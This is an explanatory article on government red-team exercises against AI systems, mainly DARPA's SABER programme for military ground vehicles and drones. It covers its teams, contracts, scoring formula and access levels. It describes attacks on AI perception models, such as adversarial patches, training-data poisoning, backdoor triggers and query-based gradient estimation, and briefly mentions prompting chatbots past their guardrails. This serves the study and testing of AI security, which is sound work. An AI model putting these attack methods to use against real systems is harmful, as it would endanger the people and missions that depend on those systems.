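# Red-team exercises against AI systems in shared government test environments

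## What a red-team exercise against an AI system is

A red-team exercise is an authorised attack on a system by people acting as its enemy, so that the owner learns of weaknesses before a real enemy finds them. Armed forces have long run such exercises, and computer-security specialists adopted the practice from them. Governments now run them against AI systems, including self-driving military vehicles, drones and the large commercial models behind chatbots. Attackers and owners often meet at a scheduled event on a government-provided test range or network, under rules about what the attackers may touch, how much they may know and whom they may tell afterwards.

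CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, traces the terms "red team" and "blue team" to American war games in which blue teams fought enemy red teams. The red team still plays the adversary, and the blue team is whoever owns, operates or defends the target. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, the Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024) defines a red team as a multidisciplinary group with authority to emulate a potential adversary's attack capabilities. Because the team is emulating an adversary, it should use only means that a plausible enemy has.

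The target of a red-team exercise is the system under test. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), from the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), includes representative users and maintenance devices in that system, along with the hardware and software. A soldier who watches a drone's video feed is therefore part of the system. If she overrules the model's mistake, the attack has achieved less than the model's output alone would suggest.

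The term "red-teaming" has come to be used more loosely for AI than in the military, where it requires an opponent with an aim. CSET found that many people use it for a group that tries to make a chatbot produce unwanted text, and participants at its December 2024 workshop acknowledged that no best practices existed. *AI Red Teaming*, written by Spring and Bawa for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), extends the term to any third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security.

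That aim separates a red-team exercise from several tests that resemble it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or images with known answers, used to score any model. Testers can make a benchmark harder to cheat by hiding it from developers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, provides for such a hidden dataset, which also includes conditions absent from the training data. Unlike a fixed dataset, a red team watches what the system does and changes its approach in response. Routine tests can then cover threats that a red team has already uncovered, as the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) suggests for the US Air Force.

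A penetration test is closer to a red-team exercise. The Department of War defines it as an effort to circumvent or defeat a system's security features, so it mainly shows whether an intruder can get in. A red team that wants to stop a vehicle may be able to do so with a painted board beside the road, without breaking into the vehicle's systems. In a bug bounty, the owner invites a crowd to look for flaws, and the department allows for both classified and open versions. Crowds bring variety, and CSET values public exercises for building expertise among ordinary users, but the participants choose their own targets and nobody asks them to defeat a mission.

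### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

Most of these systems use machine learning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes this as letting a model work out a procedure from a large number of examples, with corrections when its output is wrong, instead of having developers write the procedure themselves. A perception model, for example, turns camera or radar data into labels such as "person" or "passable ground". It may have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and engineers generally cannot tell what any one of them means. Partly because of this opacity and the models' sensitivity to small changes in input, the department concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

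Evasion misleads a model while it is in use. A typical model computes a score for each label and reports the label with the highest score. The attacker alters the scene just enough to give a wrong label the highest score, and the alteration need not mean anything to a person. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides from the US defence research agency DARPA, shows a decoy and camouflage used against an infrared target-recognition system. The decoy is meant to make the model report a nonexistent target, and the camouflage is meant to keep it from detecting a real one.

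In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the examples the model learns from, so the model is faulty before anyone uses it. Ordinary tests will probably catch a fault that worsens the model's performance in general. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular mark or signal, called the trigger, appears in its input. The National Academies describe a test in which Air Force testers simulate a backdoor attack to see whether the software that monitors the model detects the change.

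In an extraction attack, an attacker sends a model many inputs and studies the answers. The attacker can then learn how the model works, build a copy, or recover some of its training data. A copy also lets the attacker rehearse an evasion attack in private. Official terminology is unsettled. The Department of Defense ordered tests against "extraction" in its 2024 manual, but the glossary defined the word as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which is a routine step in data processing. The glossary listed questioning a model separately, under "interrogation".

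### The pipeline around the model

Between the world and a model's output lies a chain of equipment and software, the AI pipeline. Bastian laid one out for a battlefield system. Sensors record the surroundings. A data pipeline takes in the recordings, stores them and sorts them. Developers train a model on the result, evaluate it and package it, and further software sends the package to the machine in the field, where a program runs it on live data. Engineers call that last step inference. He marked eight points at which an enemy could interfere:

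1. The surroundings in which the owner gathers training data. An attacker alters the scene, and the bad examples enter from the world itself.
2. The sensors, which an attacker can manipulate directly.
3. The feed from the sensors to the data store, which an attacker can corrupt in transit.
4. The database, where an intruder can poison what is already stored.
5. The model, which someone with access can alter during development.
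6. The inference feed, the stream of data on which the model depends while it is working. An attacker degrades it.
7. The model's answers, which an attacker can probe to learn about the model or to recreate its training data.
8. The scene at the moment of use, where an attacker places a backdoor trigger or a patch that the model misreads.

A tester who has only the finished model on a laboratory computer can feed it pictures, probe its answers and try out patches. Because the tester supplies the input, the test leaves out attacks that jam a sensor or corrupt a feed. An enemy may also have tampered with the training scene, the database or the model beforehand. If that left a backdoor, the laboratory pictures will reveal it only if one of them happens to contain the trigger. Planting the backdoor and showing the trigger are parts of one attack, carried out months apart and in different places.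 DARPA calls such a sequence an AI kill chain, and Bastian complained that most academic work ignored both the full pipeline and the attacks that someone could physically carry out.

Laboratory tests can also exaggerate the danger. Researchers had shown by 2014 that whoever controls a model's input can manipulate the model, according to DARPA's *SABER* web page, but they have typically tried such attacks in far more controlled conditions than a battlefield allows. A patch that fools a model in a still image may fail when seen through dust or at an angle, or when the vehicle checks its camera against a laser scanner. Tests of chatbots can also differ from real use. CSET points out that an application that exchanges data with a search engine or a weather service can fail in ways that a test of the language model alone will not reveal.

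### Six phases of testing, and DARPA's claim

Military testers work in two settings. Developmental testing takes place during design and looks for faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply. Operational testing examines how the system performs when its intended users operate it. Operational cyber testing calls for representative users and an operationally representative environment. According to DOT&E (2018), the Pentagon's operational test office, this may include the network defenders, the help desk and the other systems that exchange data with the one under test.

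The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020) divided this work into six phases, with developmental testing in the third and fourth and operational testing in the last two. Testers work openly with the system's owner in a cooperative phase and act as an enemy would in an adversarial one. The right-hand column below shows what Bastian matched to each phase for AI security in March 2025.

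| Cybersecurity phase | What happens in it | AI counterpart in 2025, on DARPA's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the requirements | Testers examine what security and resilience the system must have, and plan | "Conceptualize" requirements |
| 2. Characterise the attack surface | They identify the routes an adversary could take and plan how to measure harm to the mission | "Conceptualize" attack surfaces |
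| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | They look for weaknesses during development and check the repairs | "Isolated" identification |
| 4. Adversarial developmental testing | Adversarial teams attack critical functions in a mission setting | None |
| 5. Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Testers characterise security in an operational setting and scout the system for the next phase | None |
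| 6. Adversarial assessment | They measure what a realistic attack does to the missions of a trained unit, and how well the defences work | None |

Testers repeat the first two phases throughout, because a change in the design or in the threat can open new routes.

Bastian showed three blanks under the heading that assessment of AI-enabled battlefield systems "does not exist", and elsewhere he made the same claim about operational AI red teaming as a whole. He was the programme's manager, speaking at a proposers' day, where DARPA briefs organisations that may bid for its contracts, and the claim was the programme's case for its own funding.

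The claim was too strong on paper, because three months earlier the Department of Defense had issued its manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual requires testers who examine whether a system survives attack to include counter-AI techniques (data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction) and to consider the data, the model and the sensing as possible targets. But this requirement takes up only a few lines and refers testers to more general manuals for the procedure. There is little sign of a method specific to AI, which was much of what Bastian said was missing. Requiring tests for evasion fills none of the four gaps he listed, which were guidelines for certifying AI red teams, testing grounds for them, adequate tools, and worked-out tactics.

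The Pentagon was already replacing the six phases that DARPA used as its yardstick. Slides from CSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre, mapped the "current" phases to a future scheme, and DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, advertised a webinar on retiring the phases and some of their names. In July 2025, Standard (2025), a deputy director in the developmental-test office, said in *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* that there were "no more six phases". A cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting has replaced them in developmental testing, and the Department of War made it a formal procedure in February 2026. The two operational phases survive at least in the navy, whose operational test command kept a section for each in its October 2025 handbook (OPTEVFOR, 2025).

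Spring and Bawa argue that AI red teaming needs no separate phases and belongs within the framework that engineers have used on software for more than four decades. To show that ordinary software is also dangerous and hard to predict, they cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software performed operations in the wrong order and caused several deaths, and a flaw in the web server NGINX that could let an attacker take control of the machine by changing a few bytes. Their argument is persuasive about procedure, and Bastian's own plan fits it, since he proposed to fill the blanks with the same phases that cybersecurity testers used. It is less persuasive about technique, because scanning a vehicle's code will not reveal the board that its camera misreads.

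Guidance has grown since 2025. Standard announced an online appendix on cyber testing of AI-enabled systems for that August, and in September the Department of Defense published its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which warns that black-box AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. But the Department of War's 2026 manual lists 26 types of cyber developmental test, from cloud testing to threat hunting, and none is specific to AI, though the manual does define data poisoning. Bastian's claim is now more accurate as a complaint about practice than as a description of the rules.

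### Vehicles on a range, models in an evaluator's hands

SABER is DARPA's 24-month attempt to establish the practice by building an exemplary red team and having it attack existing machines. Bastian named two targets, an unmanned ground vehicle that navigates cross-country on its own and a drone that must complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control when an enemy jams or hijacks its link. In both cases the red team attacks perception so that the errors affect later decisions. For example, a vehicle that misjudges its position or the ground ahead plans a worse route, and slows down or fails to arrive. DARPA wants to assess ground and aerial systems that could be in service within one to three years. The slides describe the programme's design and set targets for the red team, but they report no results.

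Commercial frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are a very different target. Spring and Bawa describe a US task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), set up to test advanced models for dangers to national security and public safety. It was led by the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and works through agreements with developers. In the simplest form of such a test, the red team types prompts into the model, trying one phrasing after another to get past its guardrails, rather than blinding a camera. The mission is also harder to define. CSET notes that how much a model helps someone break into a computer network depends on that person's skill, how they use the model and which network they have chosen. Government evaluators therefore have to guess at an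 enemy's aim, which SABER's planners could simply write down.

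## How the SABER exercises are organised and scored

SABER's planners want the red team to slow down a ground vehicle and make a drone fail its missions. DARPA hires contractors to build the attacks and borrows the machines from the groups that work on them. A government team carries out the attacks and measures their effect. DARPA then rates the red team with a single score that combines damage, time and cost. With some plausible weights, an attack that does almost nothing scores better than one that slows the vehicle by a fifth.

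### Who builds the attacks and who carries them out

In March 2025 DARPA invited bids for Bastian's programme and divided the participants into three technical teams. The first consists of contractors, several of which (TT1.1) find or build individual means of attack. DARPA's examples include a glare-resistant material for printing patches that still work in sunlight, and a way into the data store that supplies a vehicle's training images. One other contractor (TT1.2) combines the results into a toolkit, which has to account for the printer, the viewing angle and the weather when it generates a pattern for a patch.

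The second team (TT2) is the blue team. Its members already do research for DARPA or other parts of the government, and they lend their AI-enabled systems and support the experiments. The third (TT3) is the government team, which may include officials, national laboratories, and government-funded or university research centres. Its members plan each event, handle the logistics, carry out the attacks, and write up the tactics and lessons for other military users.

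Bidders did not have to cover the whole range of attacks. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that a group with only offensive cyber skills would be competitive, because DARPA would assemble a mixed red team from the winners. Bastian's slides label only the contractors "Red Team", but DARPA told bidders that the government team is also part of it. At an event, the contractors help with their own tools, the integrator fits the tools together, and the government team uses them on the target. All members of this combined red team share what they make with each other.

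In the longer term, Bastian hopes for a software agent that takes in information about a target's pipeline and recommends which tools to use on it. According to his slides, a team without such an agent would be picking attacks at random.

### An assessor on the attacking side

Under Bastian's solicitation, the government team designs, sets up, runs and evaluates the exercises. It therefore assesses attacks that it carried out itself, some with tools it helped to develop. How much this matters depends on the question the assessment has to answer.

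The arrangement gives reasonable independence for judging whether a vehicle can withstand attack, since the assessors did not build the vehicle and have no obvious interest in a flattering result. SABER's own hypothesis is harder to test this way. Bastian proposed that a red team with the new tools can assess battlefield systems more effectively than a team without them. The same government team sets a baseline with existing tools in the first experiment and then tries to beat it. A half-hearted first attempt would make the later gains look larger. This could happen without bad faith, because people tend to put more effort into tools they have spent months building.

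DARPA guards against one conflict of interest by barring contractors from advising the agency and doing technical work for it at the same time, unless the deputy director grants a written waiver. The ban also covers national laboratories and the other research centres, so a laboratory on the government team cannot normally win a contract to build tools for the same programme. The ban does not require attack and assessment to be kept separate.

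Controlling what the red team knows about the target is also difficult. DARPA planned to vary this from full knowledge of the model to almost none. It also said that the government team would give the contractors general information about the target, so some of the team's members must learn about the target from the blue team. Those members, or others on the team, then take part in the attack. A tester who helped set up the vehicle would know too much to play an attacker who is supposed to know almost nothing. DARPA may well intend to separate people within the government team, but neither the solicitation nor the FAQ describes how.

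Some of the measurements, such as a vehicle's average speed, leave little room for favouritism. Deciding which runs to count, whether two days' weather was comparable, and how to price an engineer's time involves more discretion. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, is an obvious candidate for an outside office that could check such decisions. DARPA hopes that DOT&E will take up SABER's methods, and SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, an article based on an interview with Bastian, lists it among the programme's partners, but the published plans give it no part in scoring the experiments.

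### Contracts

DARPA had expected to begin in early November 2025, but the first contracts on record started on 1 February 2026. HigherGov, a commercial database of US government contracts, lists an award of up to $3,888,370 to BAE Systems (*HR001126CE030*, 2026) and one of up to $4,699,075 to Lockheed Martin (*HR001126CE029*, 2026). Both contracts run until 31 January 2028, and each drew 51 bids, according to the database. DARPA pays BAE's costs plus a fixed fee instead of a fixed price. According to the award notice for Bastian's programme, the research was too uncertain to price in advance, and officials had little or no past data from which to estimate the effort.

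In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) noted that DARPA might award more contracts, and at least one more followed. On 4 May, Kitware (2026), a software research company in New York State, announced a two-year, $4 million contract, with Scientific Systems Company on its team. Kitware is developing physical-world attacks, which is TT1.1 work. The three awards total about $12.6 million. None of the three announcements names the company that will integrate the toolkit.

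The contractors are building attacks, and any protection will come later, from whoever acts on the findings. DARPA told bidders that it wanted vulnerability assessment and was not interested in defence. Some of the publicity is misleading about this. The trade magazine's headline has BAE helping to "defend" military AI, and Kitware's announcement begins with techniques to "protect against" attacks.

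### Two exercises, eight experiments

In the first exercise, the red team tries to reduce the ground vehicle's average speed. According to Bastian's solicitation, the vehicle will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, a laser scanner and radar. A bidder asked whether defeating one of these sensors would be enough, and DARPA replied that the red team would have to consider effects on several. In the second exercise, the red team tries to lower the drone's mission success rate. The drone, which has rotors, will probably carry only ordinary and thermal cameras. But it can approach from any direction, while a ground vehicle tends to follow a predictable path, so an attacker can place something beside that path in advance.

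DARPA's solicitation does not name the vehicle. The bidder who asked about its sensors called it RACER, after DARPA's programme for fast driverless off-road vehicles, and DARPA answered without correcting the name. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a test in which four RACER vehicles scouted rolling country at Fort Knox in Kentucky. They drove and detected targets on their own, but a human operator had to approve any shot. RACER vehicles are supposed to be at least as fast off-road as a human driver. The article does not connect the test with SABER.

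Both exercises focus on discriminative AI, which interprets an input instead of generating text or pictures. Bidders can expect small models of this kind and no language models. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry's red teams were working on generative AI and neglecting "classic machine learning" in battlefield systems.

Each nine-month exercise contains four experiments of about a week each, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the government team attacks with existing tools to establish a baseline. The contractors' tools come in from the second experiment onwards, and the contractors work on them at their own premises between experiments. The blue team also brings a working pipeline that can retrain the model during an exercise, so the red team can try to poison its data. When a bidder asked whether the blue team was certain to retrain on the poisoned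 data, DARPA gave no guarantee, but it did promise to test poisoned pipelines. This is realistic, since a real enemy would have no guarantee either, but it means a poisoning attack could fail in an experiment simply because nobody retrained the model that week.

The calendar dates below are arithmetic. They apply the published schedule to a start on 1 February 2026, and DARPA has not announced them.

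| Programme month | Calendar month | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | February to May 2026 | Preparation |
| 5, 7, 10 and 13 | June, August and November 2026, February 2027 | Ground-vehicle experiments (bidders budgeted for trips to Seattle) |
| 14, 16, 19 and 22 | March, May, August and November 2027 | Drone experiments (bidders budgeted for trips to West Point, New York) |
| 23–24 | December 2027 and January 2028 | Wrap-up |

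On this count, the red team should have completed two experiments by early October 2026. No public report of either seems to have appeared, but because the programme is secretive, this is weak evidence about whether they took place. The real schedule may also be later. Kitware announced its contract only a month before the first experiment was due, though this may not have caused a delay, because DARPA expected little or nothing from contractors at the baseline. The plan could also have changed since March 2025. DARPA amended the solicitation for Bastian's programme twice before bidding closed, and moved the deadline for proposals from 6 May to 3 June.

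### Attacks have to pass through the AI

The red team may use almost any route into the system, but it must cause the harm through the AI. Bastian's solicitation gives three examples. The red team may break into the machine to copy the model's weights (its parameters) and use them to prepare a better attack. It may also alter the weights or the sensor input so that the machine steers the wrong way. It is not allowed to bypass the AI and take over a ground vehicle's steering directly. The last two attacks could send the vehicle off course in the same way, but only altering the weights or sensor input does so through a corrupted AI component.

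Bastian drew the rule as a grid of attack vectors and effects, each of which can be AI or conventional. Conventional means cyber or electronic warfare (the use of radio and other energy to jam or mislead sensors). AI effects are in scope whichever vector the red team uses, while conventional effects are out of scope even if the red team used AI to achieve them.

In answers to bidders, DARPA said that the red team may exploit flaws in the computer that runs the model, or in the software that delivers the model to it, if this worsens the AI's output. The red team may not launch cyber attacks on the nodes from which the blue team commands its machines. One bidder asked about an attack in which the model's answer remains correct but triggers a fault in the code that receives it. DARPA accepted this as long as it had the intended operational effect. In reply to a similar question, it said that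 it did not care about creating cyber effects. A sign that a drone reads correctly but that makes its route planner freeze would therefore probably count, while a sign that only gave the attacker access to the drone's files probably would not.

The solicitation is not entirely consistent on this point. It lists degrading "base system functions" among the electronic-warfare effects the government team may need, which looks like an effect the rule excludes. DARPA may have meant supporting measures, but the text does not make this clear.

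Under the solicitation, attackers also have to gain access themselves. Nobody gives them database credentials, installs a backdoor for them, or hands over the model's weights before the attack. Someone who wants to corrupt a camera's images must gain access to the camera or put an adversarial patch where the camera will see it. DARPA later said that it would try several levels of access.

The scope rule keeps the exercise focused on AI. Cyber red teams can already test whether an intruder can seize a vehicle's steering, and under SABER's scoring, quick and cheap attacks earn more. Without the rule, the red team might do best by jamming a radio link, and DARPA would learn nothing about AI. But an enemy will not follow the rule, so a vehicle that withstands every attack in the exercise may still be easy to hijack by conventional means. Its owner therefore needs the ordinary cyber tests as well.

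### Feedback without repairs

Making the blue team's systems more robust is outside SABER's scope, yet DARPA told bidders that sharing feedback with the blue team "certainly will happen". DARPA did not explain its reasoning, but the two positions are compatible. SABER has two years and a limited budget to produce a working red team, a toolkit and a set of documented tactics. Repairing a perception model is a separate project, and the people who built the model are better placed to do it if they are told what went wrong. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) includes showing what works for the defenders among a red team's tasks.

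Leaving repairs out may also keep the red team's scores comparable over time. Suppose the red team slows the vehicle with a painted board in August, and the blue team retrains the model on pictures of the board before November. The same attack would then do less damage, and the red team's score would fall even though its tools were as good as before.

DARPA has published no rule that freezes the blue system between experiments, and the system seems likely to keep changing. In the first exercise, the blue team has its own goal of raising the vehicle's average speed in increasingly difficult terrain, and Bastian described hardening drones against electronic warfare as ongoing work. If the red and blue teams improve at the same time, a change in the score will reflect the work of both.

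The red and blue teams do not confer during the tests. A bidder asked whether attackers could watch the vehicle and react to its behaviour, and what the blue team would tell them about it. DARPA replied that the red team would learn from the assessments but that there would be no "back-and-forth with the Blue Team". This is realistic, since an enemy may see a vehicle swerve but cannot ask its engineers why. It also helps DARPA control how much the attackers know about the model, since every answer from an engineer would tell them something.

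The attackers may misread what they see. For example, a vehicle that slows near a patch may have slowed because of mud. The government team, as assessor, has to compare the attackers' notes with the vehicle's own records before anyone can say that the patch worked.

It is unclear whether the blue team will actively defend itself. When a bidder asked if the systems would have countermeasures, DARPA said only that the experiments would look at how stealthy the attacks were.

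### The red-team effectiveness score

DARPA measures SABER's progress with the red-team effectiveness score, which it abbreviates to ARTE and which Bastian's slides shorten to R:

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the target's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. If an attack slows a vehicle from an average of 20 km/h to 16 km/h, P is 0.8. T is the time the red team needs to generate and deliver the attack, and C is the cost of doing so. DARPA scales both T and C from 0 to 1, where 1 is the maximum. The red team wants all three numbers to be low.

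The θs are weights for how much each quantity matters in the setting of the exercise. In Bastian's version they add up to one, so the expression in brackets is a weighted average of P, T and C, and the score is one divided by that average. An attack that does no damage and uses the maximum time and money scores 1, and better attacks score higher, with no upper limit.

Cost includes computing resources as well as paint and radio equipment. DARPA set no limit on computing power in advance but said it would count computing resources in the red team's effectiveness. It also intends to account for decisions by a person supervising the machine. The formula has no separate term for those decisions, so they can affect the score only by changing the target's performance.

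In an example with invented numbers, damage has a weight of 0.5, and time and cost have weights of 0.25 each. The baseline attack has P = 0.8, T = 0.6 and C = 0.5. The weighted average is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.675, and the score is 1/0.675, or about 1.48.

DARPA expects the score to exceed the baseline by 10% in the third month of an exercise, by 20% in the sixth and by 40% in the ninth. (Bastian's slides label the 20% figure a "metric" and the other two "goals", which suggests that the contractors' formal test comes in the sixth month.) Starting from the example, the red team can reach each target by doing more damage or by working faster and more cheaply:

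| Target | Score | P needed if time and cost stay the same | T + C needed if damage stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.48 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 10% higher | 1.63 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 20% higher | 1.78 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 40% higher | 2.07 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

If the red team reaches the 40% target through damage alone, the vehicle's speed under attack drops from 16 km/h to about 8 km/h, but if it does so through time and cost alone, the speed stays at 16 km/h. The second kind of progress matters too, because an enemy can repeat a cheap attack along a whole route. But a commander can't tell from "40% better" alone which kind the red team has made.

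The formula can also reward attacks that do little or no damage. Doing nothing takes no time, costs nothing and leaves P at 1, so with the weights above it scores 1/0.5 = 2.0, which is 35% better than the baseline attack. DARPA would presumably refuse to count it, since an AI attack effect has to degrade or deny the system's operation. But it would be harder to refuse an attack that slowed the vehicle by 1% at very little expense. With P = 0.99 and T and C both at 0.05, that attack scores 1.92, or 30% above the baseline. DARPA has not published its weights, but a heavier weight on damage solves the problem. If time and cost share the rest equally, the baseline attack beats doing nothing once the weight on damage exceeds about 0.73.

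The choice of scaling can also change the score. Suppose the red team halves the time and cost of its attack and does the same damage. In the example, its score rises by 26%. If DARPA instead took the baseline attack's time and cost as the maximum, T and C would both start at 1, and the same improvement would raise the score by 38%. According to Bastian's solicitation, DARPA will choose the scaling procedure based on the baseline results, which is another reason to want an outside check.

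The ground vehicle and drone exercises will be difficult to compare. DARPA may change the weights for the drone, and the baseline is likely to mean something different. The government team is supposed to use only existing tools in the first experiment of each exercise, but by the time the drone exercise begins, the team will have a toolkit from the ground vehicle exercise. If that toolkit counts as an existing tool, the drone baseline will be higher and a 40% gain will be harder to achieve.

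DARPA responds to some of these objections by saying that it designed the metric to show a range of workable trade-offs, not to pick a single best attack. Bastian's slides accordingly plot damage, time and cost on three separate axes. On this reading, the three figures are the main result and R is a convenient summary, so any report of the exercises should include all three.

The formula has no term for stealth or repeatability, although DARPA said that it cared about both. Repeatability counts only if the assessors average P over many runs. Speed is also an imperfect measure of harm. If an attack makes the model mistake a ditch for flat ground, the vehicle may drive faster than usual until it reaches the ditch. If the run ends before then, P exceeds 1 and the attack seems to have helped.

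### Failure rates and risk in the slides

Two statements about the score in Bastian's slides cannot be right as written. The first concerns P in the drone exercise. The slides define P as N/B, where B is the blue system's performance without an attack and N is its performance under attack. But the accompanying table gives "mission success rate" for B and "mission failure rate" for N.

This example uses the weights, time and cost from the earlier one, with a drone that normally succeeds in 90% of its missions. A weak attack reduces the success rate to 81%, so the drone fails in 19% of missions. A strong attack reduces it to 9%, so the drone fails in 91%.

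| Attack | Score with success rate as N | Score with failure rate as N |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.38 | 2.63 |
| Strong | 3.08 | 1.28 |

Using the failure rate reverses the ranking, so the red team would score best by not attacking the drone. For the strong attack, P would also be slightly more than 1, outside its permitted range. The solicitation for Bastian's programme has the sensible version, a ratio of the same performance measure with and without the attack. The table in the slides probably lists each side's goals, and somebody then reused its headings for the formula.

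The second statement, that 1/R "is a proxy measure for operational security risk", is backwards, because 1/R is the weighted average of P, T and C, which falls as attacks become more damaging, faster and cheaper. In the worked example, 1/R drops from 0.675 to 0.48 when the red team meets its 40% target. Taken literally, this would mean that finding a better attack had reduced the risk to the vehicle by 29%.

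It makes more sense to read 1/R as a rough measure of resistance than of risk. A high value means that this red team needed a lot of time and money to do little harm. A measure of risk would have to rise with R and include an estimate of how likely an enemy is to try the attack. The solicitation's account of the score does not mention risk. The owner may be safer once a friendly team has found a weakness, but that depends on repairs, which are outside SABER's scope and not included in the formula.

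## How much the red team is told about the system

The success of an attack also depends on what the attackers knew when they prepared it. A red team with a copy of a vehicle's perception model can try thousands of board designs on a computer before it paints one, while a team that knows only that the vehicle has cameras has to guess. DARPA plans to compare four levels of access for SABER: white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box. Researchers also use most of these terms, but not always with the same meanings, and DARPA's own statements about access are hard to reconcile.

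### Four levels of access

The levels differ mainly in what the attacker knows about the model's weights, its architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers), its training data, and its outputs. An output can be just a label, such as "rock", or a label with its score.

With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights and architecture, so it can run the model privately and inspect every step of its calculation. Definitions differ on whether the attacker must also have the training data. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, includes the data in its general definition of a white-box attack, but its section on evasion requires only the architecture and weights. A team with the architecture and weights but not the training data is grey-box under the first definition and white-box under the second. For evasion, the weights matter most because they let the attacker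 calculate how each change to the input will affect the answer.

With black-box access, the attacker knows none of these things but can submit inputs and observe the outputs. HEART's *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, part of the documentation for a library of AI testing tools, defines the term this way. NIST's definition is looser. Its black-box attacker "might have query access", so the term also covers a team that cannot query the model.

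Grey-box access falls between white-box and black-box access. The attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or have a sample of the training data. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of defences against backdoors, uses the term for anything that is neither white-box nor black-box, so a reader can learn very little from the label alone. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey of attacks that reveal whether a given record was in a model's training data, found that some studies presented as black-box were really grey-box.

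With hidden-box access, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and cannot query it.

### How attackers use what they know

Suppose the red team wants to paint a board that makes a model label a rock as passable ground. If the team has the model's weights, it can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each point of colour on the board would affect the score for "passable ground". The team adjusts each point to raise the score, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the label changes.

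A black-box team that can see scores has to estimate the gradient by experiment. It makes one point slightly brighter and submits the picture, then makes the same point slightly darker and submits it again. If f(x) is the score for picture x, h is the size of the change and eᵢ marks the point being changed, the slope at that point is roughly

[f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

A design of 100 by 100 points in three colours has 30,000 adjustable values, so this method needs 60,000 queries for one round of adjustments. More efficient methods change many points at once. According to NIST, recent ones typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries.

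Some models return only a label, so the attacker cannot see small improvements. The attacker can instead start with a picture the model already gets wrong and gradually make it more like an ordinary picture, undoing any change that makes the model's answer correct.

These methods suit a model on a laboratory bench or behind an internet service. On a test range, even 1,000 queries would be too many if each one required a new board and a separate run. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 runs would take about 333 hours, roughly twice the length of a week-long experiment. The vehicle's camera takes many pictures during each run, but an attacker beside the track sees only how the vehicle behaves. Unless the organisers let a black-box team query the model on a bench, the team may be little better off than a hidden-box team.

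MITRE's *Black-Box Optimization*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI, describes black-box attacks as generally less effective than white-box ones, though they require much less access. They also need more queries, which the victim may be monitoring. An attacker who cannot query the model at all has to prepare the attack on a stand-in and hope that it transfers to the real target.

### Hidden-box and no-box access

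"Hidden-box" is the least familiar of the four terms. Bastian's solicitation calls for bidders with experience in hidden-box methods, but neither it nor the FAQ defines the term. When a bidder asked whether the scenarios would include "no box" access, DARPA replied that they would include "hidden-box" access, which suggests it considers the two much the same.

Published definitions of no-box access and its close relatives all rule out queries, but they differ in what else the attacker may have. Li and Guo (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, allow only a small number of examples from the same subject area as the target. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives a reason for keeping the number small. An attacker with as many examples as the owner used for training could build a similar model, so keeping the training data secret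 would offer little protection.

Other definitions allow the attacker more knowledge. The "blind" attacker in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) has a limited set of labelled examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data. In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), the attacker knows the dataset it will corrupt and the general family of models the target belongs to.

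SABER's hidden-box teams will probably know more than Li and Guo's attacker, because DARPA promised its contractors general information that includes the target's AI infrastructure. The closest published match may be "black box without probing", from *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), in which the attacker has limited or no knowledge of the model and may not query it while constructing the attack.

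That restriction is hard to enforce outdoors. If the red team sees the vehicle swerve at one board and redesigns the next board in response, it has made a query, even if the answer was vague. To keep hidden-box conditions, the organisers would have to make the team finish all its designs before the first run, or keep the designers away from the track.

An attack can be strong even when the red team knows this little. Li and Guo trained small models on only tens of pictures, prepared attacks on those models, and tried them on a commercial service that recognises celebrities. The service's average accuracy fell to 15.40%. An attack prepared on a ready-made face-recognition model did about as well, so a better substitute model would have gained them little. However, they tested photos on an online service in 2020, and conditions are much harder for a board on a test range.

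### What else the red team might know

Attackers can know a lot about one part of a system and nothing about another, so their knowledge doesn't always fit on a single scale from white-box to hidden-box. NIST also separates an attacker's knowledge from six capabilities, such as control over the training data, control over the input and the ability to submit queries. For example, a team could know every weight in a model and still be able to alter a camera's picture only by putting something in front of the camera.

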